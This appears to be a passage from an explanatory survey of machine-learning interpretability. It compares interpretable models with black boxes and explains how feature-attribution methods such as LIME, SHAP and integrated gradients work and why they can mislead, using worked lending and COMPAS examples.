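Language does not fit neatly into Rudin's division. Predicting the next word is a noisy problem by Rudin's definition, because many different words can follow the same opening of a sentence, yet large networks are far better at it than simple models. Besides noise, Rudin's argument requires that simple models can approximate the complex ones, and no one has found short, readable models that do so for language.

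### Recent comparisons on tables

Even on tabular data, how much accuracy an interpretable model loses depends on the kind of model. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several on seven datasets using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. On one dataset, boosted trees scored 0.974, a decision tree 0.932 and logistic regression only 0.358. The paper's own model, which scored 0.955 on that dataset, is a neural network with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal values as a small number of active features. It beat boosted trees or came within 0.02 of them on six datasets, and was 0.064 behind on the seventh.

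*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller gap. Across 55 datasets, a modified version of a large pretrained model for tables averaged 82.87% accuracy, compared with 83.33% for the strongest version of the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. Users can see how much weight the modified model puts on each training example, but not which features it uses, because it measures similarity between examples using 512 numbers that a neural network computes. A loan applicant could learn which past applicants counted most, but not whether income or age made them count.

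Interpretable models can also take more computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that methods that explicitly search for short models take significantly longer to train.

### Rebuilding a black box from its explanation

One could also keep the black box and explain it. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) asked how much a user would lose by doing so. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, one should be able to rebuild the model's predictions from that explanation.

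The researchers turned each explanation into one curve per feature. To predict a new case, they added the heights of the curves at that case's feature values. They fitted only the overall level, so that a good score could not come from a sophisticated second model. The four methods they tested included partial dependence plots and SHAP. For income, a partial dependence plot shows the model's average output after setting everyone's income to $20,000, then to $30,000, and so on. SHAP divides each prediction among the features. The study covered 13 real datasets, 9 synthetic designs and four kinds of black box, with 20 random splits into training and test data.

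For the real classification datasets, Selbæk and Hammer report the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box (average of four kinds) | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
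| Linear model | 0.883 |

The black box was more accurate than the additive model, and its SHAP explanation carried almost as much information about the outcome as the additive model did. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a user who explains the black box gets the extra accuracy and loses little of what the interpretable model would have shown. They present this as evidence against Rudin's position but say it doesn't settle the debate, because their scores don't measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

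This kind of interpretable model does perform worse, by 0.017, but the gap does not apply to interpretable models in general. The additive model had no terms for combinations of features, while decision trees and Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model do include combinations. The researchers also chose datasets with mostly continuous features and left out those dominated by yes-or-no features, which are common in criminal records.

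The conclusion about explanations is less secure, because a rebuilt predictor can predict the outcome well and still be a poor copy of the black box. Selbæk and Hammer compared the rebuilt predictors with the black boxes' outputs. SHAP reproduced about 80% of the variance in those outputs and partial dependence about 70%, so even the better explanation missed about a fifth.

Much of the missing information is about interactions between features. Suppose a model outputs "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds, and each condition independently holds half the time. If either condition is fixed at any value, the output is still "yes" half the time, so both curves are flat. This suggests that neither feature matters, although changing either one always reverses the output. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that curves for single features cannot show interactions. They also point out that an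 explanation spread over forty features could score well on their test and be useless to a reader.

They do prove that adding up partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model if the features are independent. In their simulations, modest correlations of 0.3 did little harm. At a correlation of 0.85, rescaling the curves improved the fit to a neural network by 59%, so the original curves had fit it poorly. They also removed one real dataset on which partial dependence failed disastrously for one model, and they admit that this removed evidence of the failure their theory predicts.

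### Same predictions, different features

Correlated features cause a more basic problem. When two inputs are always equal, as with the prior arrests and prior charges discussed earlier, the data don't determine which one a model will use. Suppose a lender records both the income each applicant stated and the income their employer confirmed, and the two are equal for every past applicant. Half of the applicants earn more than $40,000. Of these, 90% repay their loans, compared with 10% of the rest. Model A predicts repayment if stated income is above $40,000. Model B does the same with confirmed income, and model C requires both to be above $40,000.

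All three models make the same prediction for every applicant in the records, and each is wrong 10% of the time. Shuffling stated income among the applicants raises model A's error to 50%, because its predictions then have nothing to do with who repays. Model B's error stays at 10%. Model C's rises to 30%, because it still correctly rejects most people whose confirmed income is low.

Dividing the new error by the old one gives model reliance, the measure from Fisher and colleagues described earlier. In their formal definition, one draws two people, *a* and *b*, independently from the population. Write *y* for the outcome, *x* for the feature being tested, *r* for the other features and *L* for the loss. Then

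model reliance = E[*L*(*f*(*xₐ*, *r_b*), *y_b*)] ÷ E[*L*(*f*(*x_b*, *r_b*), *y_b*)],

where E is the average over all such draws. The top half gives person *b* the feature value of person *a* and leaves everything else about *b* unchanged.

| Model | Reliance on stated income | Reliance on confirmed income | Reliance on both, scrambled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
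| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The difference between models A and B matters when the columns differ. An applicant who exaggerates can distort model A's prediction but not model B's.

Selbæk and Hammer's test would miss this difference. If an explanation wrongly attributed model A's predictions entirely to confirmed income, the predictor rebuilt from it would still match model A's prediction for every applicant in the records, so the explanation would get a perfect score despite being wrong about which feature the model uses.

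Real data rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but the same thing happens with features that overlap. Rudin and colleagues measured how much models of about equal accuracy relied on three features in the FICO data.

| Model | Accuracy | Outside estimate of risk | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
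| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Scrambling the outside estimate raises the boosted trees' loss by 18% but the additive model's by only 1%. Scrambling the share of credit in use has the largest effect on logistic regression and none on the additive model. So an interpretable model can match a black box while relying on quite different features. A lender who replaced the boosted trees with the additive model would have a model people can read, but reading it would not show how the boosted trees worked.

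### The range across all good models

Since one good model can rely on a feature that another ignores, Fisher and colleagues propose reporting the whole range. They choose a reference model and a margin ε, and take every model in a given class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of the reference model. This is a Rashomon set measured from a reference model chosen in advance. "Model class reliance" is the interval from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set:

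[ min MR(*f*), max MR(*f*) ], over all *f* in the Rashomon set.

If the lower end of the interval is well above 1, every good model in the class relies on the feature. If the upper end is close to 1, none of them gains much accuracy from it. A wide interval means that reliance on the feature depends on which good model one has.

The interval also depends on how one groups the features. In the lending example, it runs at least from 1 to 5 for stated income and for confirmed income, because a model can ignore either column if it uses the other. But if the records contain nothing else that predicts repayment, a model needs at least one of the two to reach a 10% error rate. Scrambling both columns together shows this, since all three models then have a reliance of 5.

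ProPublica had relied on a single imitation of COMPAS. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to a large class of models that predict COMPAS scores fairly well, and found the least and the most that any of them relied on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one good imitation relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does, but not that any imitation has the same form as COMPAS. The assumption is weaker than ProPublica's, but outsiders cannot check it either.

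Computing the interval requires searching a class of models for the extremes. Fisher and colleagues give procedures for linear models and some more flexible ones, and leave neural networks as an open problem. For small decision trees, the program TreeFARMS can list every good model. Users can browse the 1,365 best small trees for predicting rearrest from the Broward County data in one display of its results. An official who objects to using sex as a feature could look for a tree that leaves it out.

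### Ranking correlated features

Many users want a ranking of features instead of a range. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are correlated with one another. A faithful ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance score for the first is higher. A stable ranking stays the same after the model is retrained with different random choices. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

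To prove this, suppose that training sometimes produces model A, which scores stated income higher, and sometimes model B, which scores confirmed income higher. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking must give the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is wrong about one of the models. The general theorem assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, some trained model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher.

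The researchers checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The central theorem needs no axioms beyond that one assumption. Their formulas for how lopsided the scores become in boosted trees depend on further axioms about how often such trees split on each feature. They describe the results of these formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions. They argue that ordinary training almost always satisfies the theorem's assumption, but part of that argument is informal. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

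Importance scores can differ between two models and still be right about each, so the theorem does not show that the scores are wrong. A bank that has deployed model A and wants to know which features the model relies on needs a ranking that is faithful to A, and it doesn't matter that retraining would have produced a different ranking. Instability matters when someone treats the ranking as a fact about borrowers or expects it to stay the same after the next update of the model.

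For those cases, Caraker and colleagues suggest training many models with different random choices and averaging each feature's scores across them. In simulated data, correlated features swapped places in the ranking 16% to 19% of the time with a single model and 3% to 4% of the time with an average of 25. One pair of features in a breast-cancer dataset still swapped about 30% of the time with 25 models, and its order became stable only with 50.

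Averaging scores across models requires extra training and gives equal scores to features that are interchangeable in the data. In the lending example, averaging models A and B gives both income columns a reliance of 3, which is a fair summary of what training tends to produce but is wrong for both models. For debugging a particular deployed model, the researchers recommend reporting that model's own scores with a warning that they are unstable.

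### What a model's features say about the world

A model uses a person's income if changing the income figure changes the model's output. Someone who mistypes an applicant's income can change model A's prediction without making the applicant any more likely to repay. A model can also use income when a good prediction doesn't require it, because another model might do equally well with job title and postcode. A feature that one model doesn't use may still be relevant. The additive model for the FICO data gains nothing from the share of credit in use, but logistic regression relies on it more than on the other two features in the table.

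Breiman made a similar point against statisticians who infer the causes of an outcome from the weights of a single fitted model. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data and reach opposite conclusions about the causes, even though both models passed the usual tests. Looking at the whole Rashomon set helps, because a feature that every good model relies on is more likely to carry information that other features lack. Fisher and colleagues hope that some of the good models will rely on a feature as much as the real process does, in which case the range of reliance across the set would include the true value.

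Even a feature that every good model needs may not cause the outcome it helps predict. If all accurate models of loan default relied on the share of available credit in use, paying off a credit card might lower a borrower's risk, or high balances might just be common among people who have lost their jobs. Rudin recommends answering causal questions with causal inference methods that do not depend on any one predictive model. For instance, a lender could help a randomly chosen group of borrowers pay down their cards and see whether fewer of them default.

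## How do post-hoc methods decide which input features mattered?

A lender who keeps using boosted trees can't explain a decision by reading them. The usual substitute is feature attribution, which scores each feature's part in one output (other post-hoc methods identify concepts or similar training examples instead). Attribution methods measure how the model's output changes as its input changes. They change the input in different ways, so their scores mean different things.

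Two small models show the differences. Suppose a lender flags risky loan applications using two facts. The first, *x₁*, is 1 if the applicant missed a payment last year, and the second, *x₂*, is 1 if the applicant has other loan applications open. The AND model flags an application if both are true, and the OR model does so if at least one is true.

| *x₁* | *x₂* | AND model | OR model |
|---|---|---|---|
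| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models flag an applicant with both problems, whose input is (1,1). But the applicant needs different advice in each case, because fixing either problem removes the flag under the AND model, while under the OR model the applicant must fix both. The obvious baseline is (0,0), an applicant with neither problem.

### Occlusion

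The simplest method is to replace one feature with its baseline value, run the model again and record how far the output falls:

score of feature *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with feature *i* set to its baseline value).

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply, and if a ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest internal pattern in a late layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the label depended most on the wheel. A strong internal response to a feature was therefore a poor guide to whether the output relied on it.

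For the loan applicant, occlusion gives each fact a score of 1 under the AND model and 0 under the OR model. These scores correctly indicate whether changing that fact alone would change the output. But an applicant who sees two zeros may conclude that neither fact matters, when the two together are the only reason for the flag. Removing both at once would reveal this, although with twenty features there are more than a million combinations to remove.

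### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", tests many combinations and summarises the results in a small linear model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of parts missing. For images, this means greying out patches.
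3. Run the black box on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most *K* parts to the black box's outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

Write *z* for an altered copy and *z′* for the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it still has. The linear model *g* minimises

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))², with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² ÷ σ²).

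Here *D* is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become less like the original.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's explanation gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

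The loan models have only four possible inputs, so one can use all of them. With equal weights, the best linear fits are

AND: −1/4 + *x₁*/2 + *x₂*/2

OR: 1/4 + *x₁*/2 + *x₂*/2.

The feature weights are identical and only the constants differ, so someone who looks at the weights alone cannot tell which model made the decision.

LIME's closeness weights change this. If each missing fact divides a copy's closeness weight by four, the feature weights are 0.8 under the AND model and 0.2 under the OR model. If the closeness weights fall faster, the results approach the 1 and 0 of occlusion. The choice of σ therefore partly determines whether LIME measures a feature's average effect across all combinations (large σ) or its effect when nearly everything else stays in place (small σ).

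Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, although one can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies. They also note that the parts used in the explanation may not be able to express what the model uses. For example, a list of present and absent patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because sepia tone is a property of the whole image.

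### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they are used to divide what several players earn together. Applied to a model, the method starts from the baseline and adds the features one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in output when it is added. That change depends on the order, so the method averages each feature's credit over every possible order.

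As a formula, with *n* features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*. The value *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Two features can be added in two orders. Under the AND model, adding the first feature changes nothing and adding the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so each scores 1/2. Under the OR model, adding the first feature raises the output from 0 to 1 and adding the second changes nothing, so each feature again averages 1/2.

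Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a set of ways to estimate these values for machine-learning models. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all describe an output as a constant plus one number per feature. Using results from game theory, they showed that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions:

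- The constant and the scores add up to the model's output.
- A feature that is missing from the input scores zero.
- If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's score does not fall.

LIME's equal-weight fit breaks the additivity condition in the loan example because it gives 3/4 for the flagged applicant under the AND model, while the model itself outputs 1.

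Lundberg and Lee also showed that one can compute Shapley values with a LIME-style fit by using a particular weight for each altered copy. If a copy keeps *s* of the *n* features, and C(*n*, *s*) is the number of ways to choose *s* features from *n*, the weight is

(*n* − 1) ÷ [ C(*n*, *s*) × *s* × (*n* − *s*) ].

With four features, each copy that keeps one or three has a weight of 1/4, and each copy that keeps two has 1/8. Nearly empty copies count as much as nearly complete ones, while in LIME they count least. The complete and empty copies get infinite weight, which forces the fit to be exact for both. Lundberg and Lee named this version Kernel SHAP.

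A Shapley value is a feature's fair share of the difference between this output and the baseline, where "fair" is defined by the three conditions. For both applicants, each fact correctly gets one half, even though only the AND applicant could escape the flag by fixing one problem. Someone deciding which problem to fix has no particular reason to want shares that meet those conditions.

### Gradients

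If a model's output changes smoothly with its inputs, the gradient measures how fast the output changes as each feature moves slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to make saliency maps, which show the gradient of a class's score for every pixel. Each map needed only one backward pass through the network. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), accurately describes a pixel with a large gradient as one where a small change would most change the prediction. Its description of the network as "looking at" such a pixel is less precise, because an output can depend heavily on a pixel whose gradient is zero.

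To use gradients on the loan models, we need formulas that also accept fractions. The product *x₁x₂* matches the AND model at all four inputs, and *x₁* + *x₂* − *x₁x₂* matches the OR model. The gradient with respect to *x₁* is *x₂* for AND and 1 − *x₂* for OR. At (1,1) these are 1 and 0, so the gradient distinguishes the models.

This success depends on the formula. A different AND model might output 1 whenever *x₁* + *x₂* is above 1.5, and 0 otherwise. It makes the same decision for every real applicant, but its gradient at (1,1) is 0 because small changes have no effect there. Decision trees also jump between values, so gradients don't help the lender who uses boosted trees.

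Neural networks can have flat regions too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, even though *x* is the only input and setting it to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

### Integrated gradients

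Sundararajan and colleagues deal with flat regions by following the gradient all the way from the baseline *x′* to the input. They move every feature along a straight line at the same time, average the gradients on the way, and multiply each feature's average by the distance it travelled:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂*f*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*)) ÷ ∂*xᵢ* ] dα.

The number α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In practice, people replace the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods on tabular data, uses 50 steps. In the flat example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so *x* gets a score of 1. The scores always add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), a property called completeness.

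As the input moves from (0,0) to (1,1), the AND formula's gradient rises steadily from 0 to 1 and the OR formula's gradient falls from 1 to 0, so both average 1/2. The gradients at (1,1) distinguish the two models, but averaging them with the gradients nearer the baseline removes the difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain how integrated gradients relate to Shapley values. On a graph of the two loan facts, integrated gradients follow the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1), while Shapley values average the two routes along the edges, which change one fact at a time. The two methods can give different answers. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half, because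 the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one of these results "seems somewhat subjective".

Their practical argument is stronger. A 100-by-100-pixel image has 10,000 features, so switching them from baseline to image one at a time, in a single order, would take 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients need 20 to 300. The edge routes also pass through mixtures of image and baseline that may be very unlike anything in the training data.

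The table gives the score of each fact for the applicant at (1,1), with a baseline of (0,0) where the method needs one.

| Method | AND | OR | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1 | 0 | How much does the output fall if only this feature is removed? |
| LIME, equal weights | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is the feature's average effect across all combinations? |
| LIME, weight cut to a quarter per missing feature | 0.8 | 0.2 | What is its average effect, counting nearby combinations more? |
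| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | What is its average contribution across all orders of arrival? |
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | How fast does the output change if the feature moves slightly? |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much of the change on a straight line from the baseline is due to this feature? |

### The choice of baseline

Suppose the lender compares the flagged applicant with someone who has other applications open but no missed payment, so the baseline is (0,1). Under the AND model, Shapley values and integrated gradients now give *x₁* a score of 1 and *x₂* a score of 0, although the model and the applicant haven't changed. The missed payment gets the full score because it is the only difference between the two people. Under the OR model, both features score 0 because that model flags the other person too.

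Both baselines are valid, but each compares the flagged applicant with a different applicant who wasn't flagged. If a lender reports the scores without the baseline, readers can't tell which comparison the scores explain.

Photographs have no obvious baseline equivalent to an applicant with no problems. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image and recommend checking that the network's score for it is close to zero. But the formula multiplies each average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, which is zero for a black pixel. A wolf's black nose would therefore get an attribution score of zero even if the classifier relied heavily on it.

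SHAP usually replaces the single baseline with a sample of real examples. *AGOP-IxG* uses 200 from the training data. When a feature is "absent", SHAP fills in its value from each of these examples and averages the model's outputs. Suppose half of past applicants had each problem, independently of the other. With both features absent, the average output is 1/4 for the AND model and 3/4 for the OR model. At (1,1), each feature then scores 3/8 under the AND model and 1/8 under the OR model. The two models' Shapley values therefore differ when the baseline is a typical mixture of applicants, although they are equal when it is (0,0).

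When features are correlated, people must also choose how to fill in the features outside *S*. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given the features in *S*, so the filled-in values should be ones that normally occur with those features. This expected output is difficult to estimate, so in practice people often assume that the features are independent and fill in values from any example.

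Recall the lender whose records contain both a stated and a confirmed income, always equal, and the model that uses only stated income. Half of past applicants earn more than $40,000, and the model predicts that they will repay. For an applicant earning $60,000, the two versions of SHAP give these scores:

| How absent values are filled in | Stated income | Confirmed income |
|---|---|---|
| From any applicant | 1/2 | 0 |
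| From applicants who match on the known features | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Filling in from any applicant correctly shows that this model doesn't rely on confirmed income, since changing it never changes the output. Matching gives confirmed income half the credit, because you can infer someone's stated income from it. But matching uses only inputs that could occur in the records, whereas filling in from any applicant runs the model on people who stated $60,000 and had $20,000 confirmed.

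In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace many disagreements between methods to hidden choices like these. They propose a checklist of ten items for researchers to report with their scores.

### Inputs unlike the training data

If the wolf classifier trained only on ordinary photographs, nothing in its training determined what it should output for a photograph with a grey square in the middle. Covering the snow with the square might lower the score for "wolf" because the snow is gone, or because the square itself affects the score. The measured effect therefore depends on how the model extrapolates to images unlike its training data.

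The test shows exactly what the classifier outputs when a grey square replaces the snow. But people usually want to know what the classifier uses in real photographs, and for that purpose a drop caused by the square itself is misleading.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large the problem can be. The researchers trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour.

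| Training and test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both original | 76.68% |
| Original training images, 90% of test pixels replaced | 0.5% |
| 90% of pixels replaced in both | 63.53% |

The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed to name the object. The original network failed because it had never seen such images, so its failure was not evidence that the missing pixels were important.

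Hooker and colleagues based a test of attribution methods, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), on this result. A method scores every pixel in the training and test images. The researchers replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means the method was better at finding informative pixels. They tested 18 ways of computing scores on three image collections, training five networks for each setting.

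Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than random choice, and often did worse. They also failed to beat a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network. Averaging the scores from 15 noisy copies of an image, a method called SmoothGrad, did not help. But squaring the scores before averaging them helped a great deal, and so did using their variance.

The researchers also tried ROAR on artificial data with 4 informative features and 12 useless ones. They deliberately ranked the useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the wrong ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held up until they started removing the informative ones.

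As Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, however, retraining means that they measure the accuracy of a different network from the one the method explained. For the model that uses only stated income, a perfect explanation puts stated income first. If that column is removed and the model is retrained, the new model will use confirmed income and be just as accurate, so ROAR would count a correct explanation as a failure. ROAR's poor results for integrated gradients show that this method is bad at finding all the pixels that carry information about the label, but not that it misdescribes the original network.

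Good results on ROAR are also hard to interpret. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) blurred finished attribution maps. Blurring uses no information about the network, so it can't make a map more informative about what the network does. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some improvements were small. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce such problems.

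The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Song and colleagues removed a random half of each image in a collection of bird photographs. A retrained network was 71% accurate when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% accurate when they formed one rectangle, since a network can predict a scattered pixel from its neighbours. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image. So those two methods may owe part of their advantage to removing pixels in clumps.

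### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The data scientists checked whether the methods agreed on the top features, on their order, and on whether each feature had pushed the output up or down. Hardly any compared the scores directly, because the methods use different scales.

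The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, and gradient times input, which multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. For a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk categories from seven features, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

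The highest and lowest agreement between methods both occurred on images. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement is easier on patches because an image has far fewer patches than pixels, but the two comparisons also used different methods, which could also explain some of the gap.

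On the tabular data, gradients consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients. This is expected from the formulas, since gradients and SmoothGrad measure how fast the output changes, while the other two also take account of the feature's size. Suppose a linear model adds 2 points for each missed payment. For an applicant with no missed payments, the gradient is 2 and the integrated gradient from a baseline of zero is 0. Both are correct, so disagreement alone does not show that either method has failed.

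Practitioners need to know this when they choose between explanations, but many do not seem to. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, some of them from the interviews, pairs of explanations of the COMPAS network chosen because they disagreed strongly. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it and gradient times input in 7% of the pairs that included it. A third of the reasons they gave were general views about a method, such as its theory or how recent it was. In another third, participants said one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% they said LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

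People who rely on intuition tend to favour plausible explanations over faithful ones, so they can reject a correct account of a model that relies on race. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements between explanations in their own work, half used personal rules of thumb, 36% had no clear way to decide, and only 14% suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each is correct under its own assumptions. That is reasonable if nobody has said what the scores are for, but there is one right answer when an applicant asks whether clearing the missed payment would remove the flag. The lender can find it by setting *x₁* to 0 and running the model again. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves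 that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing on such questions.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods give similar explanations of them. This would spare users a confusing choice, but methods can agree without answering the user's question. For example, Shapley values, integrated gradients and the equal-weight linear fit all give the OR applicant scores of one half, and none of them shows that fixing only one problem would be useless.

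Attributions can also differ between models, even when the method is the same and the models' predictions agree. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows this using SHAP and links the differences to the type of model. The models may really be using different features, as they were in the case of stated and confirmed income. A lender who moves from boosted trees to a neural network may therefore have to give applicants new reasons for unchanged decisions.

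## Why can attribution scores be wrong about the model?

Shapley values gave the AND and OR applicants identical scores, although only the AND applicant could escape the flag by fixing one problem. Two toy models prove little about the networks people use, but Bilodeau and colleagues proved in *PNAS* in 2024 that, for any input, any sufficiently flexible family of models contains two that get the same scores but respond differently to changes in that input.

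### What a complete and linear score measures

The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness, as in integrated gradients, means that the scores for an input *x* add up to the model's output at *x* minus its average output over the baseline:

φ₁ + ... + φₙ = *f*(*x*) − E[*f*(*X*)].

Here φⱼ is the score of feature *j*, and E averages over the baseline examples *X*.

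Linearity concerns additive models with one curve per feature. A method is linear if feature *j* gets the same score in such a model as it would if its own curve *fⱼ* were the whole model. Together, the two properties fix the scores of every additive model:

φⱼ = *fⱼ*(*xⱼ*) − E[*fⱼ*(*Xⱼ*)].

Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP when it fills in absent features from any example. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for the version of SHAP that fills in matching values, but have not proved one.

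In an additive model, then, a score is the height of a curve at the input minus its average height over the baseline. It doesn't measure the curve's slope near the input. Suppose a model's approval probability depends only on income, and a lender explains the output for someone earning $50,000 against a baseline of $20,000. The table shows four possible models, each linear between the listed incomes.

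| Model | $20,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 | Score for income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| Dip, then rise | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | helps |
| Rise, then dip | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | hurts |
| Flat above $40,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | none |

A feature can have a score of 0 whether raising it helps, hurts or does nothing, and it can have a score of 0.4 even when raising it does nothing.

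### Guessing from the score

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as someone running a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input. For example, the first could be that the model's output stays constant as income varies within $10,000 of the applicant's own, and the second that it rises with income. The user sees the attribution scores and then decides, possibly with some randomness, whether to reject the first hypothesis.

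Specificity and sensitivity measure how good the user's rule is. Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps "flat" when the model is flat, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects "flat" when the model rises. Each is measured on the flat or rising model where the rule does worst. A perfect rule has a value of 1 for both. A rule that ignores the attribution scores and rejects "flat" at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 for any other percentage as well.

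The theorem states that no rule based on complete and linear scores can beat the coin:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Suppose a rule rejects "flat" with probability *q* when income scores 0. In the table, income scores 0 for both the flat model and the one that dips and then rises, so the rule rejects "flat" with probability *q* for both. It is right about the flat model with probability 1 − *q* and about the rising one with probability *q*, so its specificity is at most 1 − *q* and its sensitivity is at most *q*.

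Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to any input and any pair of hypotheses by showing that one can choose a model's behaviour near the input and the feature's attribution score separately. They fix the behaviour inside a neighbourhood of the input, continue the curve outside it as a straight line, and tilt that line until the average over the baseline produces the score they want. This works only if the feature can vary around the input and the baseline includes examples outside the neighbourhood.

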